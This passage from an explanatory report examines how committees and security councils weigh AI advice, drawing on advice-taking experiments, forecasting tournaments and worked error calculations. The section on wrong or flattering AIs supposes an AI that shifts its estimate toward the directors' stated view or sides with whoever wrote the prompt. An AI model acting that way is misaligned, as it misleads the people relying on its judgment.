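The exercise measured none of these effects. It had no comparison group facing the same crisis without an AI, and it did not record how far anyone moved towards a recommendation. Its conclusions are what informed people expected in 2024, which included both resistance to the AI and deference to it, much like the conflicting laboratory results.

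### An AI trained on the council's own papers

Another proposal would use AI at an earlier stage. CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, which Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias wrote for the incoming Trump administration, recommends adapting a language model to summaries of past council meetings and combining it with new intelligence. The model would summarize earlier debates, draft questions for the departments and help draw up a menu of options. CSIS also proposes "interagency playbooks" that draw on each department's data about its programs, and AI-generated scenarios for testing a strategy before a crisis.

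Under this plan, the AI would mainly advise the staff who prepare a decision, rather than give the president a verdict at the end. Officials would be more likely to take its advice at that stage, but also more likely to build its errors into their positions.

A model trained on the council's conclusions may repeat the council's mistakes. If the model's estimate is the committee's estimate plus some random error of its own, the formula for correlated errors gives it a best weight of zero, because it adds no new information even though it looks like a second opinion. The fresh intelligence and departmental data in the CSIS proposal would therefore make the model useful for checking the council's judgment, while the old papers would mainly help the council recall its past work.

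Even the model's memory would have gaps. Curlee writes that a director for Iran needs to know how the CIA, the Pentagon and the Treasury each prepare their work, and that no manual explains this. Officials take 12 to 18 months to learn it on the job. CSIS says the model would not replace experts, but much of the expert staff that was supposed to work with it has since left.

### Which results could carry over from student pairs

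The result most likely to carry over is that a committee will move only a little once it has agreed on a position. Departments have more reason to avoid reopening an agreed paper than two students have to avoid reopening their estimate of pet ownership, because the students lose only a minute, while the departments may lose concessions that took weeks to negotiate. If every department has to consent to a change, a late opinion from an AI is even less likely to shift the committee's position than a late opinion was to shift a pair's estimate.

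In the 2019 studies, forming separate judgments first made pairs more accurate but no more open to advice. This may also apply to councils, where departments usually arrive with their own positions, so members' having first thought for themselves is no reason to assume that a council will listen to an AI. Their positions may also be less independent than they look if they all rest on the same intelligence reports.

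Hierarchy could weaken or reverse the difference between groups and individuals. A president needs nobody's consent to change course, so an AI has to persuade only one person. But hierarchy can also leave a group with fewer independent opinions. When a radio host asked Trump in March 2026 whether cabinet members spoke their minds, he said they did and added, "I convince them all to, let's do it my way." Suppose a president and five advisers hold independent views of equal quality. An equally good AI's view should then get one seventh of the weight. If the five advisers have adopted the president's view, the six people hold only one independent opinion, and the AI's view should get half.

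A former official told CNN that people feared bringing the president bad news. An AI could be valuable in such a setting because it has no career to protect. But the people who choose what to ask it and present its answers could still soften the message to protect their own careers.

In nearly all the experiments, the adviser and the judge both want the right number, but officials may use an estimate to win an argument for their department. Treverton recalls an under secretary of defense who joked that whenever the State Department wanted a military solution, his stock reply was that it would take 100,000 soldiers and cost $10 billion. Averaging such a figure with an honest estimate gives a worse result than the honest estimate alone. Departments might discount an AI's advice if a rival department built it, because they suspect it serves that department's interests. If they all regard the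 AI as neutral, they might instead use it to settle disputes, as some groups did with COMPAS, and the council would then rely on it more than an individual would.

Secrecy makes advice harder to check. An AI with access to every classified program might base its advice on facts that nobody else in the room could confirm, and officials might distrust it for that reason, as the student teams choosing a pilot seemed to distrust their chatbot. If the AI lacked that access, officials who had more information would be right to discount its advice.

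Records of presidential meetings show that hawkish advisers had about as much effect under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones, which does not support some scholars' argument that experience makes leaders harder to sway. Experience with the adviser could matter more. The quiz teams learned over many questions which agent to trust, but a council seldom faces the same kind of crisis twice, and it never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

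## What the experiments predict when the adviser is more accurate than the committee

In the experiments with pairs, the adviser usually knew about as much as one member did. If an AI is clearly more accurate than any member, a committee that gives its advice the same weight as one member's opinion loses most of the benefit of that advice.

Suppose five directors estimate next year's sales. Each is typically off by about €10 million, scaled here to an error variance of 1, and any two directors' errors correlate at 0.5. By the formula for dependent opinions, their joint estimate has an error variance of 0.6. The AI is typically off by half as much as a single director, so its error variance is 0.25, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. The best weight for its advice is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.25), or 71%.

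If individuals would give this advice a weight of 30%, the adjusted 1/N rule predicts that the five directors will give it only 10%. Directors who first agree on €40 million and then receive an AI estimate of €60 million would therefore settle on €42 million, although the best estimate is about €54 million. The table shows the expected squared error of each response, assuming that nobody is biased.

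| What the committee does | Directors' errors correlate at 0.5 | Directors' errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Moves 10% of the way | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Adopts the AI's estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uses the best weight | 0.18 (weight 71%) | 0.11 (weight 44%) |

With correlated errors, moving 10% of the way to the AI's estimate gives the committee only about a quarter of the possible improvement. One director who consulted the AI alone and gave its estimate a weight of 39%, the average across the field, would have an expected squared error of 0.41. If the rule starts from the same 39%, the whole committee's expected squared error is 0.46. On these assumptions, five directors who first agree on a figure do worse than one director using the same AI alone.

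If the directors' errors are unrelated, their joint estimate is already better than the AI's, but they should still move 44% of the way toward the AI's estimate because it makes different mistakes. Moving only 10% leaves their error 48% above the minimum, whereas the correlated committee's error is nearly three times its own minimum.

Under the rule, a group of five always gives advice one third of the weight that an individual gives it. This is correct if the members err independently and the adviser is as accurate as each of them. As the adviser becomes more accurate, the best weights for groups and individuals converge.

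| AI's error variance | Best weight for one director | For five, correlation 0.5 | For five, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 71% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 92% | 80% |

Everyone should adopt the answer of a perfect adviser, so being in a group would then be no reason to discount it.

Schultze and colleagues derived the rule for advisers who are as able as the members, so applying it here is an extrapolation. The directors might also notice that the AI gives good advice. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, individuals gave 48% weight to advisers whose description suggested good advice. From that figure, the rule predicts that the committee would give the AI 16% weight and have an error of 0.43, still far above 0.18.

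Most of the loss comes from treating the AI's estimate as one of six equal opinions. Suppose the directors showed only the ordinary reluctance of a person who gives an equally accurate adviser 30% weight instead of 50%. They would then give the AI 60% of the weight it deserved and move 42% of the way to its estimate. Their error would be 0.24, about the same as the AI's alone.

### How accurate the AI is likely to be

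Forecasting tournaments offer the best recent comparison between AI and skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots in a Metaculus tournament. The team of professionals led the team of bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

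The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. One system ranks above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, many of which concern one-off events. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it extrapolated their performance since then.

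Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, though the company has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It has not found that language models equal superforecasters in its client work, but it admits that the sample is small. It also says that the Metaculus professionals have led "by a large margin", which was true in early 2025 but not in either season of 2026.

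Few committees consist of professional forecasters, so an AI that matches the professionals would probably beat a typical board on questions about public events. It is harder to say whether its errors would be half as large as a director's, because tournament scores measure the accuracy of probabilities, not the distance from a true number. One tournament question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Tesla's board would know about orders and factory problems that never reached the news, and an AI without that information might have no advantage over the board.

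The quality of the advice also depends on how people build the system. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus entered its own bots, which gave the news and a standard prompt to models such as GPT-5.1. None of these bots finished in the top ten. The winning bot, according to its maker, ran several research processes in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. A director who types a question into a chatbot may get advice closer in quality to the forecasts of Metaculus's own bots than to the winner's.

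A committee could test the AI by recording its forecasts and the members' separate forecasts on the committee's own questions. With enough outcomes, the committee could calculate the size of everyone's errors and how strongly they correlate, which are the formula's only inputs. This is feasible for quarterly sales, but a board makes too few acquisitions to learn much this way.

### Discounting, deference or tiebreaking

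The directors may discount the AI's estimate, as pairs did with advice from people. They are most likely to do this if they have already agreed on a figure, need everyone's consent to change it, and are used to having power.

Individuals who have already made a judgment also resist AI advice. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI correctly disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), individuals overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The study's figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time. Participants accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice in only 62% to 67% of trials, so they would have done better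 by always following the AI.

The directors are more likely to defer to the AI if it gives its estimate before any of them has taken a position, they know little about the question, and nobody can check the answer. The groups advised by COMPAS, who met most of these conditions, agreed with it more than individuals did. In the sales example, adopting the AI's estimate outright gives an error of 0.25, about half the error from discounting it, so trusting an adviser this accurate too much does less harm than trusting it too little.

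People may not defer to an AI even when it has an equal vote. In an experiment reported in *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), ten pairs of English teachers each ranked three student essays with an AI that could speak and vote as their equal. The teachers thought the AI made the result more objective and fair, but they treated it as secondary because it could not take in their arguments or follow the discussion. A hidden operator ran the AI under fixed rules that imitated the technology of the time. Current models follow a discussion much better, so teachers might now take such an AI more seriously.

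On a yes-or-no question, the directors might use the AI mainly to settle disagreements, as some groups did with COMPAS. Suppose one director is absent and the other four are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. They would split two against two in 26% of cases. If they broke these ties by tossing a coin, they would be right 78% of the time overall. If they let an AI that is right 90% of the time break the ties instead, they would be right 89% of the time overall.

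The AI then has no influence in the other 74% of cases. It can matter much only if the directors often disagree and regard it as neutral. If they have talked one another into agreement, the AI has no tie to break, even when they are all wrong.

### If the AI is wrong, flatters the committee or shares its errors

The directors may overestimate the AI's accuracy. The next table shows the correlated committee's expected squared error if the AI's error variance is really 1, the same as one director's, or 4, which means its typical errors are twice as large as a director's.

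| Weight on the AI | AI's variance 0.25 | AI's variance 1 | AI's variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 71% | 0.18 | 0.55 | 2.04 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Discounting the AI's advice protects the committee from a bad AI. With a weight of 10%, even the worst AI in the table slightly improves the committee's estimate, while deferring to that AI makes the estimate much worse. But the directors can give the AI more weight without being sure that it is excellent, because a weight of 71% gives a better estimate than ignoring the AI as long as it is about as accurate as a single director.

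When an AI breaks ties, its errors do harm on contested questions, which are often the hard ones. If it is right only 30% of the time when the four directors split, their overall accuracy falls from 78% to 73%. The data Berger and colleagues analysed suggest this risk is real, because people and AI tended to fail on the same cases. When the AI was wrong and one person was right, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer made the same mistake as the AI 53% of the time.

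An AI might also flatter the directors by moving its estimate towards theirs. Suppose its own analysis points to €60 million, but the directors have told it that they favor €40 million, so it reports €50 million. Directors who discount it by the rule move to €41 million. Directors who defer completely move only to €50 million, short of the best estimate of €54 million, although their measured weight of advice is 100%. A flattering AI asked to break a tie might side with whoever wrote the prompt, who may well be the chair. The directors can reduce the risk by not telling the AI what they think before it answers.

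If the AI's errors correlate at 0.5 with the committee's, the best weight on the AI's estimate rises from 71% to 88%, because the directors' estimate now adds little to it. The lowest possible error also rises, from 0.18 to 0.24, which is hardly better than the AI's own 0.25. Deferring to the AI therefore adds little error, while discounting its advice still results in a much larger error (0.52). The danger is that the directors take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. If the AI relies on the same consultant's report as two of the four directors, using it to break a tie in effect counts that report again.

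### Separate estimates and when to hear the AI

Writing down separate estimates first did not make pairs more open to advice, but it could reduce the committee's error more than the AI's advice would. If separate estimates lowered the correlation between the directors' errors from 0.5 to 0.25, the committee's error would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 before it heard from the AI. Without separate estimates, giving the AI's advice a weight of 10% would lower the error only from 0.60 to 0.49. Writing down estimates takes a few minutes, but it cannot remove errors that come from a report all the directors have read.

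The directors could also see the AI's estimate after writing their own but before they talk, and revise privately. If each moves 30% of the way towards it, which is no more than individuals usually do, the average of their estimates also moves 30%, and its error falls to 0.32 instead of 0.49. They avoid the extra discount because they have no joint figure to reopen yet.

This calculation assumes the discussion does not undo the private revisions. The INSEAD experiments also suggest that hearing the AI early is risky if its advice is poor. Directors who have moved towards the same number may also give too much weight to their agreement, when they agree partly because they heard the same advice.

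### Keeping one's own opinion out of the way

In the calorie studies in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, some students weren't told the food's name, so that they couldn't form their own opinion. They saw six other people's estimates and were off by 66 calories on average. Other students knew the name and made their own estimate before seeing five other people's. They were off by 76 calories on average and kept their first estimate in 52.5% of cases.

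Skipping the first estimate was not enough. In another study, students who saw the food's name and six estimates at once, without first committing to a number, were again off by 76 calories. Knowing the food did little harm, however, if people had considered the advice first. In a third study, students used the advice to make an estimate without the name, then learned the name and could change their answer. Their final error was 66 calories, compared with 78 for students who had known the name from the start.

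Directors already know what their company sells, so that information can't be hidden from them. A practical substitute might be to have an outsider collect the directors' estimates and the AI's, remove the names, and combine them. The calorie studies did not test anonymous lists of this kind, and their participants worked alone with advice from other people, not from an AI.

Treating all six estimates equally would also give the AI only 17% of the weight. The committee's error would be 0.42, which is lower than 0.49 but far from the best. The directors might also dislike the method, because the students who did not know the food's name made better estimates but were less confident in them.

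### An AI that argues or manages the discussion

The next experiments tested real groups. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) returned to predicting who would reoffend. Group members made their own predictions, then saw one from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case and could change their minds. The group's decision was the majority's prediction. RiskComp was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% for Black defendants with few earlier crimes, whom the researchers had left out of its training data.

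Some groups also had a chatbot that played devil's advocate. It argued either against RiskComp's prediction or against the group's majority, and it either asked questions only at the start or took part throughout. Groups relied on RiskComp more appropriately when the chatbot argued against RiskComp and responded to what members said. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference.

The improvement came mainly on the kinds of cases RiskComp had been trained on, not on those where it was least reliable. Participants who worked with this chatbot also rated their performance and teamwork lowest, although they performed best. A committee might therefore abandon the method if its members judged it by how their meetings felt.

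An AI can also help a group without giving an opinion on the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. As in the pilot task, members had to share private information to find the right one. Two thirds of the groups had an AI facilitator, which was not told who the best candidate was. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members, and suggested an alternative when agreement seemed to come too early.

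All three members chose the right candidate in 33% of the unaided groups and 57% of the groups with AI. This result did not depend on whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. But groups with AI voted unanimously more often, and a split vote counted as a failure, so some of the improvement may reflect more agreement rather than better judgment. There is better evidence that the AI brought out information when it addressed the whole group. Those groups mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups.

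This use of AI avoids the question of how much weight its advice should get. It also leaves out the AI's own forecast, which the directors in the sales example need.

Differences in rank complicate the use of AI as a devil's advocate. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said a dissenting AI had made them feel less alone. Another saw no point in the extra effort if the outcome stayed the same. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a system that let a junior member send objections privately for the AI to present. This protected the member's anonymity but often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied. Counterarguments that the AI generated itself improved the atmosphere.

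### Combining the judgments by formula

The directors could decide in advance how to combine their estimate with the AI's, instead of debating its advice. They need to know everyone's accuracy to calculate the best weight, but averaging the two estimates equally does almost as well. In the sales example, equal averaging gives an error of 0.21 if the directors' errors are correlated, compared with the best possible 0.18. If their errors are unrelated, it gives 0.11, which matches the best possible to two decimal places. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the committee's, equal averaging beats ignoring the AI unless the AI's error variance is more than three times the committee's.

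For questions with two possible answers, Berger and colleagues propose that one person and the AI judge a case separately, and that a second person makes the decision when the two disagree. The researchers simulated this procedure by recombining existing answers. It was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, and by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled data.

The advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In these cases, the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, agreed with it 71% of the time. People who received the same correct answer as advice switched to it about half as often. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, but the AI was right 77% of the time.

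The procedure amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI. Two people who vote separately and let the AI break ties would reach the same answers, so using an AI as a tiebreaker is more defensible than it may seem. Berger and colleagues' version takes less human effort, because it needs the second person in only 22% to 49% of cases.

A majority vote loses much of the benefit of an AI that is far more accurate than the people. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time. Berger and colleagues' formula for their procedure gives the vote an accuracy of about 70%. They calculate that people could have matched or beaten that accuracy by taking more of the AI's advice.

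The people in these datasets judged the cases alone, without committee discussion. A board also cannot average two strategies, and its members remain legally responsible and may refuse to be bound by a number they would not have chosen.

### Consulting several AIs

Adding more AIs helps only if they are accurate and make different mistakes. The average of three AIs like the one in the sales example would have an error variance of 0.08 if their errors were unrelated, but 0.22 if their errors correlated at 0.8. Inaccurate advisers can also make the average worse. In Wilson's results, the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

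*More Isn't Always Better* tested how advice from panels of one, three or five AIs affected individuals' predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Decisions were about three or four percentage points more accurate with three AIs than with one on the income and dating questions, but no more accurate on reoffending. Five AIs gave no further benefit on any task.

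Participants were much more likely to follow the AIs when all three agreed. On the income questions, participants who were right kept their answer only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when one AI dissented. Dissent also made participants less willing to accept correct advice, which they adopted 46% of the time, compared with 90% when the AIs agreed.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found a similar trade-off when individuals judged movie reviews with an AI's advice and a second opinion. The second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, whether participants believed it came from a person or another AI. When participants could choose whether to see a second opinion, those who asked for one sometimes became less over-reliant without rejecting more correct advice, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with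 the AI. Always showing a second opinion could therefore harm a committee whose AI is very accurate, because the AI would give few wrong answers to catch and many correct ones that the committee might reject.
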